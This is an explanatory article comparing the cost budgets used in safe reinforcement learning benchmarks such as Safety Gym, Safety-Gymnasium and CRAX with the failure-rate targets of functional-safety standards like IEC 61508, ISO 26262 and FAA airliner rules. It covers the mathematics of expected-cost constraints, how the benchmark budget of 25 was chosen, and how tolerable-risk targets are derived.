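# Safe reinforcement learning cost budgets compared with safety-critical failure rates

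## What do a cost budget and a failure rate each measure?

Safe reinforcement learning is machine learning that trains agents to do a task well while keeping unsafe behaviour within a stated limit. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment people rely on to prevent harm, such as the guard that stops a press when a hand enters it. Both fields use a number to define "safe enough". In safe reinforcement learning it is usually a cost budget, often about 25 units in an episode of 1,000 steps. In functional safety it is a failure rate, and the target for the most demanding functions can be as low as one dangerous failure in a hundred million or a billion hours.

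### Reinforcement learning with a constraint

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going better. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which is formally a function from states to probability distributions over actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to reset. The starting state, the environment and often the policy itself are random, so two episodes under the same policy can go quite differently. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected total reward, the average over all episodes the policy could produce.

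*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), the OpenAI report that introduced the Safety Gym suite of simulated robot tasks, proposes a signal separate from the reward, called the cost, with a limit on it. The report gives two reasons for preferring this to subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe act. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty produces the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty yields unsafe behaviour, and too severe a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. Second, a fixed trade-off between reward and safety does nothing to keep the agent safe during training.

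The standard formal model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It takes the ordinary description of a reinforcement learning problem (states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards) and adds one or more cost functions, each with a threshold d. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy that will

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

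where r and c are the reward and the cost at each time step and E is the expectation over episodes. People choose d; nothing in the mathematics fixes it.

By default, Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each time step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as crossing a marked hazard zone or touching a fragile object, and 0 to every other step. The summed cost is the number of unsafe time steps in the episode, which can differ a good deal from the number of incidents. A robot that spends 25 steps crossing one hazard zone gets the same total as a robot that clips 25 zones for one step each.

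A policy satisfies the budget when its average cost per episode is at or below d. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this constraint in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* for robots that learn while in operation, and note that it does not keep every run within d. They add that computing the true expected cost would take infinitely many runs, so experimenters can only estimate it from the runs they have. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object that a policy can violate the safety requirement in every run and still satisfy the budget, provided the amount of violation stays under the threshold. They consider this often unsuitable when even one event is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

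Ray and colleagues justify thresholds by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing the value further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The threshold marks that point. This is plausible for heat, wear or noise, which do no harm in small amounts, but much less plausible for collisions, since even one does harm.

Another difficulty is that optimisation tends to use up whatever allowance the constraint leaves. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions. Going left earns reward and causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the episode safely. If the designer tolerates Δ units of damage per run, the best policy goes left exactly Δ times and then right.

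### Failures per hour and failures per demand

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, treats a failure as the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function. According to the summary in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates*, the standard classes a failure as dangerous if it could put the safety-related system in a dangerous state or make it unable to perform its function, and classes all other failures as safe. In the press example, a guard that stops the machine for no reason has failed safely. Only dangerous failures, such as failing to detect a hand, count toward the target.

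A failure rate is the expected number of failures divided by some exposure. When the exposure is time, engineers use the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour (PFH). Electropedia takes its definition from the 2021 edition of IEC 62061, a machinery standard, which defines it as the average frequency with which a safety-related control system fails dangerously in performing a specified safety function over a given period. The unit is 1/h. That edition dropped the older wording, "average probability of dangerous failure per hour", but the abbreviation still has the P. The change is sensible because PFH has a unit and can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability.

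For rare failures, the expected number of failures and the probability of at least one are nearly interchangeable. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly the expected number, λt, when λt is small. At one dangerous failure per hundred million hours, the probability of at least one in a year of continuous operation is about 1 in 11,400.

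Other safety functions act only when something goes wrong, and the natural measure for those is the probability that they fail on demand. The IADC Lexicon's entry *Random Failure* quotes an ISO technical report that explains the idea with dice, where the probability of throwing a 2 is 1/6 per throw, however much time passes between throws. Converting a probability per demand into an accident frequency requires knowing how often demands occur. The chip maker Analog Devices gives an example in which the protection fails one time in ten, so the hazardous event happens about once in ten years with one demand a year, but roughly once per shift with one demand an hour. For this reason, IEC 61508 uses the hourly measure when demands come more often than once a year.

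### An average count and the chance of any violation

Reinforcement learning and functional safety both work with averages, and a failure rate is one of them. Ray and colleagues report a quantity of the same form, the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. The important difference is the size of the numbers. An expected count far below one means that even a single event is unlikely, whereas an expected count of one or more puts no limit on that probability.

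To see why, let N be the number of unsafe time steps in an episode, with costs of 0 or 1. In an episode with any violation N is at least 1, and in every other episode it is 0. The average of N therefore cannot be smaller than the share of episodes with a violation:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

By Markov's inequality, the probability that an episode contains a violation is at most the expected number of violations per episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reaches the same result by adding up the probability of being unsafe at each step. If the expected count is 0.01, at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation. If it is 25, the inequality only limits the probability to at most 25, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. So a budget of 1 or more on the expected count puts no limit on the chance of a violation.

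A policy that averages exactly 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode must commit a violation in at least 2.5% of its episodes, because an episode can contain at most 1,000 unsafe steps. The share of episodes with a violation could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

In an invented example, policy A incurs 25 units of cost in every episode, while policy B incurs 500 units in one episode out of 20 and none in the other 19. Both average 25 units per episode, so both satisfy a budget of 25. The violation-free share, the fraction of episodes with no cost at all, is 0% for A and 95% for B. A results table that lists only mean cost would make the two policies look equally safe.

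Whether A or B is better depends on what a unit of cost represents, so the average cost alone can't determine it. If any contact with a person is an injury, A injures someone in every run and B does so in 5% of runs. If brief exposure is harmless and long exposure kills, A is acceptable and B is lethal in 5% of runs.

### How small a budget would have to be

A small enough budget can serve as a limit on probability. Chen and colleagues call a policy (1 − δ)-safe when the whole run stays inside the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. By the inequality above, an expected count of at most δ violations guarantees this. If the designer wants a guarantee that 99% of 1,000-step episodes will be free of violations, δ is 0.01 and the budget must be 0.01 units per episode, which means the agent is safe in 99.999% of time steps on average. With a budget of 25 units, the agent is safe in 97.5%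 of time steps on average.

Meeting the small budget guarantees the target probability of safety, but a policy can reach that probability without meeting the budget. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this guarantee and stress that the two formulations are not equivalent. Policy B, for example, is 95% safe in the sense of Chen and colleagues, yet its average cost is 500 times the 0.05 budget that would have guaranteed that level of safety. A designer who enforces the small budget to get the probability will therefore rule out some policies that already meet the probability target, and may lose reward. Chen and colleagues bound that loss by λδT/(T + 1), where λ is a multiplier that measures how hard the small budget is to satisfy and T is the time horizon. Their proof assumes that the agent's parameters can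 represent any policy, and λ itself changes with δ, so the bound does not guarantee that the loss will be small when the safety requirement is strict.

Discounting weakens the link further. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists this discounted sum among the usual cumulative constraints. For 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, a formula from Mestres and colleagues raises the bound on the probability of a violation from δ to about 2,300 times δ. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 23, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 1. The bound is this loose because a violation near the end of the episode adds almost nothing to the discounted sum. In their experiments, a γ below 1 nevertheless worked better. They show that a stricter per-step allowance restores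 the guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. The evaluation formula in Safety Gym does not discount.

### Other kinds of constraint, and zero cost

Researchers have several alternatives to a limit on the average.

- A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's cost reaches a given level, or that the agent enters an unsafe state at all.
- A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost over the worst episodes, say the worst 5%.
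- A per-state constraint limits the expected cost in each state separately, so that good behaviour in one place cannot make up for bad behaviour in another.
- An almost-sure constraint keeps the summed cost within the budget with probability one; *Saute RL* (2022) describes this as much stronger than a limit on the average or on conditional value at risk.

Policies A and B get very different results under these rules. The policies and the thresholds below are invented. The comparison omits the per-state constraint because episode totals alone do not determine whether a policy meets it.

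| Requirement on the cost of an episode | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average at most 25 | met | met |
| Above 25 in at most 1% of episodes | met | broken (5%) |
| Above zero in at most 10% of episodes | broken (100%) | met (5%) |
| Average over the worst 5% of episodes at most 100 | met (25) | broken (500) |
| At most 25 with probability one | met | broken |
| Zero with probability one | broken | broken |

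The last row describes a zero-cost policy, which incurs no cost with probability one. For Castellano and colleagues, this is the strictest case of their constraint, with a damage allowance of zero. The distinction between counts and probabilities also disappears here. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an episode's cost is zero exactly when no state in it violates the requirement. Since costs are never negative, good episodes cannot offset an occasional bad one when the expected cost must be exactly zero. Chen and colleagues accordingly find that their two problems coincide when δ is zero.

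Evidence that a policy meets a cost budget of 25 is therefore not evidence that it incurs zero cost. An observed average cost of zero also does not mean that the expected cost is zero, because a policy that violates the constraint once in 10,000 episodes will usually complete a 100-episode test without incurring any cost. Failure-rate targets fall in this range just above zero. They allow some dangerous failures, provided that the expected number over any ordinary period of operation stays far below one.

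## Which cost budgets do the benchmarks set, and where did the numbers come from?

The 2019 Safety Gym report uses a cost budget of 25 units per 1,000 steps in its experiments, and two later benchmark suites use the same budget. None of the three papers derives the number from a safety requirement.

### What a robot can do wrong in Safety Gym

Safety Gym, by Ray and colleagues, places one of three robots on a cluttered floor. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk. In the three tasks, the robot must move to a target position (Goal), press the highlighted button among several (Button) or push a box into a target area (Push). Each time the robot completes a target, the environment sets another,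 for the full 1,000 steps.

Five kinds of object can incur a cost:

- Hazard zones are circles on the floor that the robot can cross without resistance.
- Vases are small blocks that represent fragile objects, which the robot should neither touch nor move.
- Pillars are rigid obstacles.
- Gremlins are moving objects, and the robot has to keep out of their way.
- In the Button task, the wrong buttons also count.

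The environment reports a separate cost for each kind of object, plus an aggregate cost. In the benchmark experiments, the aggregate is 1 if anything unsafe happens in a step, so a robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard zone incurs a cost of 1, not 2.

Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some and level 2 has many, which makes 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route. The robot can hit the vase in the level 1 Goal tasks and the pillar in the level 1 Push tasks without incurring any cost, so a policy with zero cost may still knock things over. Ray and colleagues describe the environments as inspired by practical safety problems in robotics, but not as exact simulations of them.

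### A budget among the hyperparameters

Ray and colleagues list d = 25 among their hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter chooses before training, and use it for every robot, task and level. They do not calculate it from an injury rate, a repair bill or anything else outside the simulation. The Safety Gym software provides the costs but leaves the threshold to "the human designer of the system". Their report opens with a much stricter example, in which robots working with people must never injure them while exploring.

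Ray and colleagues use a target cost rate of 0.025, which is 25 divided by 1,000 steps. This rate covers all of training, so a run can exceed it even if the final policy meets the budget. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, so a run exactly on target would contain 250,000 unsafe steps for Point or Car and 2.5 million for Doggo.

The budget also affects the ranking, because any agent that exceeds it ranks below every agent that meets it. If two agents meet it after equal training, one beats the other by having a higher total reward or a lower cost rate while being no worse on the other measure. For comparisons across tasks, the report adds a measure of constraint violation that counts only the cost above 25. A final policy with an average cost of zero and one with an average cost of 25 therefore both get a perfect score. The cost rate may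 distinguish them, but it reflects the agent's behaviour throughout training as well as that of the final policy.

Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate by arguing that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk, so a good measure should include all costs, not only the excess over the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with their saturation argument for having a threshold, because safety does not level off at 25 if the twentieth unsafe step is as risky as the thirtieth.

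### The same number in later suites

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym to remove its dependence on a software library that received no updates after 2021. It added more robots, speed-limited running tasks, teams of agents and a pair of robotic hands, and was released with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. The listed settings include a cost limit of 25.00 for the constrained algorithms, both single-agent and multi-agent. The accompanying text explains how to choose the settings that adjust the safety penalty during training, but not why the limit is 25.

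A cost budget of 25 per episode was still the default in June 2026, when *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presented a suite that runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable older benchmarks. The suite sets this budget for all eight of its tasks, although their episodes range from 200 to 2,000 steps.

| Suite and task | Budget per episode | Steps per episode | Budget per step | What incurs a cost |
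|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, all constrained tasks | 25 | 1,000 | 0.025 | Any unsafe contact or zone entry, 1 per step |
| Safety-Gymnasium, Ant Velocity | 25 | 1,000 | 0.025 | Exceeding a speed limit |
| CRAX, Reach | 25 | 200 | 0.125 | Each hazard zone that a robot arm overlaps |
| CRAX, Lift | 25 | 500 | 0.05 | Each forbidden foot on the floor |
| CRAX, Goal | 25 | 1,000 | 0.025 | Hitting obstacles; entering hazard zones |
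| CRAX, Height | 25 | 1,000 | 0.025 | Rising above a height limit; more cost for more height |
| CRAX, Pathway | 25 | 2,000 | 0.0125 | Stepping into hazard zones, more when deeper; falling |
| CRAX, Velocity | 25 | 2,000 | 0.0125 | Exceeding a speed limit |

A policy for the Reach task can therefore incur ten times as much cost per step as a policy for the Velocity task and still meet the same budget. What counts as a unit of cost also varies. In the Pathway task, a foot that grazes the edge of a hazard zone incurs less cost than one that lands in the middle, and in the Lift task, a six-legged robot incurs a separate cost for each forbidden foot it puts down. In CRAX, 25 units can come from more or fewer than 25 unsafe steps. For the robotic hands in Safety-Gymnasium, a unit of cost is a time step in which a finger joint bends outside its permitted range.

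A budget's strictness depends on how much cost an agent would incur without it. Ji and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores the cost. The average cost per episode was about 33 when Doggo pushed a box, and about 960 when a simulated humanoid ran as fast as it could. To meet a budget of 25, an agent would have to cut its cost by about a quarter in the first task and 97% in the second. In the easiest versions of two CRAX tasks, PPO's cost per episode at the end of training is about 20 (Height) and 15 (Pathway). Tomilin and colleagues point out that PPO already meets the budget there, so an algorithm can count as safe in those tasks without having learned anything about safety.

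A benchmark budget has to be low enough to affect behaviour and high enough for current algorithms to learn something useful. A budget of 25 meets both conditions in most of these tasks, which may be why it has stayed in use, although none of the three papers gives this reason.

### Per-step and normalised budgets

Papers also report cost in other units, and the same policy can look quite different in each. For example, a hypothetical policy might average 35 units of cost in a 1,000-step episode, in a task where unconstrained PPO averages 125.

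- As a cost per step it scores 0.035, where the limit is 0.025.
- Ji and colleagues divide the cost by the budget, which gives 1.40 with a limit of 1.00.
- Ray and colleagues take the excess over the budget and divide it by the excess of unconstrained PPO. That is 10 divided by 100, or 0.10, and the limit is zero.

A zero therefore means no cost in the first two forms, but in the third it means only that the policy met its budget. Ji and colleagues say that lower is better for costs above 1.00. In each task, they highlight the policy with the highest reward among those within the limit, so reducing a policy's cost further below the limit does not improve its standing in that comparison.

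Discounting can also change how much unsafe behavior a budget allows. *Safety-Gymnasium* and *CRAX* formally define the threshold as a limit on the discounted sum of costs, but their reported results compare undiscounted episode totals with 25. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, an agent that acts unsafely in one of every four steps accumulates a discounted cost of about 25, but an undiscounted cost of 250 over 1,000 steps. Applying the budget of 25 to the discounted sum would therefore allow roughly ten times as many unsafe steps. CRAX avoids this in training by updating its safety penalties with the budget per step, d divided by the episode length.

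### Is a positive budget a specification or a hyperparameter?

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that positive cost budgets confuse a specification, which states what the finished system must do, with a hyperparameter, which the experimenter can tune until training works well. They accept positive budgets for what they call soft constraints, such as wear or a battery that must last until the end of a mission. Where any cost stands for a catastrophic failure, they say that no amount is acceptable, so the requirement should be zero cost. They argue that a positive threshold in such cases makes training brittle and dependent on the environment, and explicitly permits some unsafe behaviour.

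The confusion already appears in the Safety Gym report. Ray and colleagues call the threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter" when they define the constrained problem, but they treat it as the point where the safety requirement is satisfied when they justify using one. The benchmarks use 25 both as the algorithm's cost limit during training and as the evaluator's pass mark afterwards.

There is also a technical reason to train with a positive budget. Many constrained algorithms are Lagrangian methods, which subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training. The weight rises while the cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. The cost can never fall below a budget of zero, so the weight can only rise, and Wagner and colleagues note that the result then depends heavily on the weight's starting value. A positive budget removes this difficulty, but this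 reason for choosing one is unrelated to how many collisions anyone would accept.

To test their claim, Wagner and colleagues trained ten existing algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of zero and again with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the higher limit made the algorithms much less safe without substantially increasing reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but safety clearly worsened.

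The loss of safety is weak evidence for their view, because an algorithm that incurs more cost when given a larger allowance is working as specified. The small gain in reward is stronger evidence, since it suggests that the larger allowance helped very little on those tasks. But Tomilin and colleagues found a larger effect on reward when they trained a Lagrangian version of PPO with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Reward fell with each tighter budget in all eight tasks, and cutting the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by considerably more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks, ranges of budgets and amounts of training (20 million steps against 500 million). Together they suggest that the benefit of a larger budget varies a good deal from task to task, which is a reason not to use the same budget everywhere.

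#### Comparing algorithms

The best practical argument for a shared budget is that it makes algorithms comparable. If one algorithm earns more reward and another incurs less cost, they can't be ranked without an exchange rate between reward and cost or a limit on cost. But any common limit works, including zero. Wagner and colleagues compared all ten algorithms with their own at a limit of zero, using the share of episodes without a violation and a "safe reward" that counts the reward from any episode with a violation as zero.

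A positive budget gives algorithms a pass mark they can reach. No algorithm in that comparison came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, so all of them would have failed there under the ranking rule in Safety Gym. But constrained algorithms tend to settle right at the budget, so tiny differences decide whether they count as safe. In the easiest Goal task in CRAX, one algorithm averages 24.9 units and counts as safe, while another averages 25.1 and counts as unsafe despite earning more reward, though nobody would choose between two real robots based on so small a gap.

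Using a cost budget of 25 in every suite doesn't make results comparable between them either. Tomilin and colleagues made their Goal and Push tasks harder than the originals, and they warn readers not to compare the scores with published ones from Safety-Gymnasium.

#### Soft constraints

Both sides agree that budgets suit gradual harms, and some benchmark costs fit that description. Time in a hazard zone could represent exposure to heat, and a humanoid that rises slightly too high has not necessarily hit the ceiling. Contact with a fragile or moving object is much harder to interpret as gradual harm. The standard Safety Gym experiments combine hazard and contact costs into one total, so a policy may use its whole budget on collisions.

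Using a single budget for all kinds of object is a choice in the experiments, not a limitation of the method. Safety Gym already reports a separate cost for each kind of object, and a constrained Markov decision process can have several thresholds. A designer could allow 25 units for hazard zones and none for moving objects.

#### Changing the number

Users can set a different budget. Tomilin and colleagues defend an adjustable one on the grounds that a self-driving car among unpredictable pedestrians can't be perfectly safe in every circumstance, whereas control of a nuclear reactor leaves no margin for error. However, their own experiment doesn't test a budget below 15, which still allows a violation in every episode. They also criticize overly conservative policies that "underutilize the available safety budget", which makes sense if the budget is battery charge but is odd if it counts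 a robot's collisions.

The pedestrian example is still a problem for a requirement of zero cost, because sometimes no policy can meet it. Wagner and colleagues partly address this by proving that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of their method converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest reward available at that cost. This gives safety absolute priority over reward, so a delivery robot would have to stay in its depot if leaving raised its chance of a collision by even one in a billion.

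In practice their algorithm is less strict. Each update must achieve a fixed share, normally 75%, of the largest cost reduction possible in one step, and can use the remaining freedom to gain reward. When they varied that share between 60% and 90%, higher values gave safer policies but less reward. The trade-off therefore remains, but an explicit hyperparameter now controls it.

Wagner and colleagues are right to criticize the budget of 25, because no benchmark paper connects it to a tolerable amount of harm. Their objection to positive budgets in general goes too far, because functional safety also uses positive targets for failure rates, even for failures that kill people. A positive budget is a real specification if someone has derived it from the amount of harm people are prepared to accept.

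## What failure rates do safety standards ask for?

In functional safety, engineers first decide how often people will tolerate a given kind of accident, then work out from that how rarely the equipment must fail. The resulting targets differ by several orders of magnitude and do not all measure the same thing.

### The main targets

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one range for the hourly frequency of dangerous failures and another for the average probability of failure on demand. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and fly-by-wire aircraft controls as an example of SIL 4, although aviation has its own scheme.

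ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the targets for airliners and describes one acceptable way to comply with the agency's rules. For driverless vehicles in the European Union, the European Commission suggests a figure in a footnote to Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of automated driving systems.

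| Standard or rule | Target per unit of time | Target per demand | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Dangerous failures of one safety function |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | As above |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | As above |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | As above |
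| ISO 26262, ASIL D | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | None | Random hardware failures that breach one safety goal |
| US airliners, catastrophic condition | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour | None | Occurrences of one failure condition |
| EU automated driving | 10⁻⁷ per hour of operation (indicative) | None | Deaths |

The European figure is current as of March 2026. That month's amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change the annex that contains the figure.

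The two IEC 61508 bands roughly match when a function faces about one demand a year. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, gives the SIL 4 limit as one dangerous failure per 10,000 demands. At one demand a year, that is one failure in 10,000 years, or about 88 million hours, which is close to the hourly limit of one failure per 100 million hours. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6*, a set of slides from 2024, restates the same bands as risk reduction, with a SIL 4 function cutting the frequency of an accident by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

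An IEC 61508 target applies to the whole chain that carries out a safety function, usually a sensor, a controller and something that moves or switches off. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* instructs users to add up the failure frequencies of all the parts and compare the sum with the limit, so a single component gets only part of that limit. The aviation target applies to one failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, and an airliner has many of them. The FAA accepts that a calculated value up to three times the target can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, because component failure data are rarely precise.

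### From tolerable risk to a number

The National Academies define risk by both the frequency and the severity of harm, which puts a rare reactor meltdown and a more common car crash on the same scale. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a particular setting. Engineers can't calculate it from the equipment, and the report says that setting it requires a dialogue with companies, regulators and the public. The level differs between a commercial airplane and the same aircraft in military service, and the Wright brothers accepted a higher risk than people accept from flying today.

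The targets vary most visibly with the severity of the failure. In the FAA scheme, a major failure condition, which might injure people, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous condition, which might kill a small number of people, should occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. For a catastrophic condition, which means two or more deaths and usually the loss of the airplane, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours.

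How often a safety system may fail depends partly on how often people are near the hazard. In an invented example, the owners of a pressure vessel decide that it may kill a particular worker at most once in 100,000 years. The worker is near the vessel a tenth of the time, and a rupture would kill someone nearby half the time, so the vessel may rupture at most once in 5,000 years. If the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, the relief system may fail on at most one demand in 500, which falls within SIL 2. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* describes this last step, which calculates the required failure probability from the demand rate and the tolerable accident rate. If the worker spent twice as long near the vessel, the allowed rupture rate and failure probability would both halve.

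ISO 26262 uses categories to make a similar judgement. Engineers rate how badly a malfunction could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could still prevent the accident. ASIL D is for malfunctions with the worst rating on all three.

#### Where one in a billion came from

The FAA traces the aviation figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all the systems on an airplane together should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Checking every hazard against a collective total proved impractical, so they assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which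 came to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

The target of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a rough accident rate, a rough share of the blame and a round guess at the number of failure conditions that could cause the loss of an airplane. The guess matters a good deal because the expected number of failures grows with the number of conditions. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 airplanes flies 60,000 hours each. If one failure condition exactly meets the target, the expected number of occurrences over the life of the fleet is 0.06. If 100 conditions exactly meet it, the expected number is six. The FAA says that the values are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and that it keeps them because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

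Commercial jets have a very good safety record. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so a person who took one flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. But this record is evidence for the whole practice of designing, testing, maintaining and flying airliners, so it can't show that 10⁻⁹ was the right number, or that a system which meets that number by calculation is safe.

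The European figure for automated driving also comes from accident records, in this case for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. At an average speed of 50 km/h, it allows about one death per 500 million kilometres. The European Commission lets manufacturers use another measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

None of these derivations is precise, but they improve on the usual cost budget of 25 because people can debate their inputs. If the public will tolerate fewer deaths, or more people are exposed, it is clear which way the target should move and by how much.

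### Why the targets are not zero

None of the targets in the table is zero, although Wagner and colleagues, who object to positive cost budgets, hold that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. The general reason, according to the National Academies, is that every system carries some risk, so safety can only mean keeping risk below a tolerable level. An airline, for example, could eliminate the risk of a crash only by not flying. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, add that excessive safety constraints may make a system less safe overall. For example, a learning system might have found a safer way to act than the one its designers imposed.

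Aviation regulators nevertheless accept part of the case for an absolute rule. The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. Designers must assume that any one component will fail and show that the airplane survives. The rule exempts failures that any experienced person would agree simply would not happen, and the FAA forbids using probabilities to make that judgement. It also exempts failures that would be catastrophic only in extremely remote operating or environmental conditions, and separate rules cover a few cases such as an engine rotor bursting. The 10⁻⁹ figure applies mainly to combinations of failures, and meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the combination can occur.

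A failure-rate target is therefore used quite differently from a cost budget. A constrained learning algorithm tends to use up its whole budget. Aircraft manufacturers also save weight and money by doing no more than the rules require, but they generally can't knowingly leave in a part whose failure would bring down the airplane, even if the expected number of crashes is within the target. A designer of a reinforcement learning system could copy this arrangement by ruling out certain actions altogether and setting a numerical target for the remaining harm.

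Some rules use absolute wording. The 2026 amendment to the European regulation requires automated valet parking to "avoid all collisions" with road users or obstacles in the vehicle's path, at a speed of no more than 30 km/h. On ordinary roads, the European Commission requires only that a vehicle reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. The stricter wording is reasonable for parking garages because a car there can nearly always stop. But the European Commission has authorities check compliance using a finite set of test scenarios, and a system can pass them all and still have a small risk of collision.

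### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 apply their numerical targets to random hardware failures, such as a relay contact wearing out or a memory chip breaking down. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but thousands of identical parts fail at a fairly steady rate. Engineers can measure this rate and use it to calculate how often a system built from those parts will fail. Part 6 of IEC 61508, which gives guidance on these calculations, therefore deals with hardware, including cases where one cause disables several components.

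Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in a program is present in every copy from the beginning and takes effect whenever inputs that trigger it occur. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and the only remedy is to change the design or the process that produced it. The standards control such mistakes through rules for specifying, reviewing and testing the software, with stricter rules at higher levels. A low failure rate alone is therefore not enough for a SIL. ABB explains that a safety function must also meet requirements on its hardware architecture and on "systematic capability", which includes how it was designed and implemented.

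The FAA makes a similar distinction. It does not count errors in requirements, design or implementation as failures, although it recognises that they can cause failures. It asks manufacturers to control these errors through development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting them. The process is more rigorous when the consequences of an error would be worse. The FAA also does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots and mechanics.

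An example from the circular helps explain why hardware is given a numerical failure rate and software is not. Suppose a catastrophe requires two components to fail, and one of them can stay broken unnoticed for some time. If the probability that it is already broken is 1 in 1,000, and the other fails once in a million flight hours, the combination occurs once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate this rate without observing a billion hours of flight because it is the product of two much larger numbers that they can check.

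The multiplication only works if the failures are independent. Two computers with separate power supplies may well break down independently. But if they run the same program, they will both produce the same error on the same input, so the second computer adds almost no protection against that error.

Software still has a failure rate, which is the number of dangerous mistakes a program makes per hour in a given environment. This rate is as real as a relay's, but it is hard to determine in practice. It depends on which situations the program encounters, so it can change when the program moves to another factory or city, and it can't be predicted from a catalogue of parts. Testing can estimate it directly, but estimating rates as low as those in the table would take an enormous number of hours.

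### Where a learned policy fits

A trained policy is software, so its mistakes are systematic failures, and every robot running the same policy has the same weaknesses. Yet the mistakes also occur with a measurable frequency, which reinforcement learning papers routinely report. A failure rate is arguably a more natural requirement for a policy than for conventional software, since nobody can read through a neural network's weights to find and correct a fault, as they can with code.

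The standards give no failure rate for a learned policy's decisions. If a safety function must meet SIL 3, engineers can look up how often its processor and sensors may fail dangerously, but not how often a policy running on that processor may choose the wrong action. They could apply the SIL 3 band to the policy as well, but they would have to justify that decision themselves. The process requirements are no easier to apply. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) say in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that conventional functional-safety standards have failed to address the particular features of machine-learning software. Bragg and Habli identify one such feature, which is that a system that keeps learning may stop behaving as it did when it was assessed.

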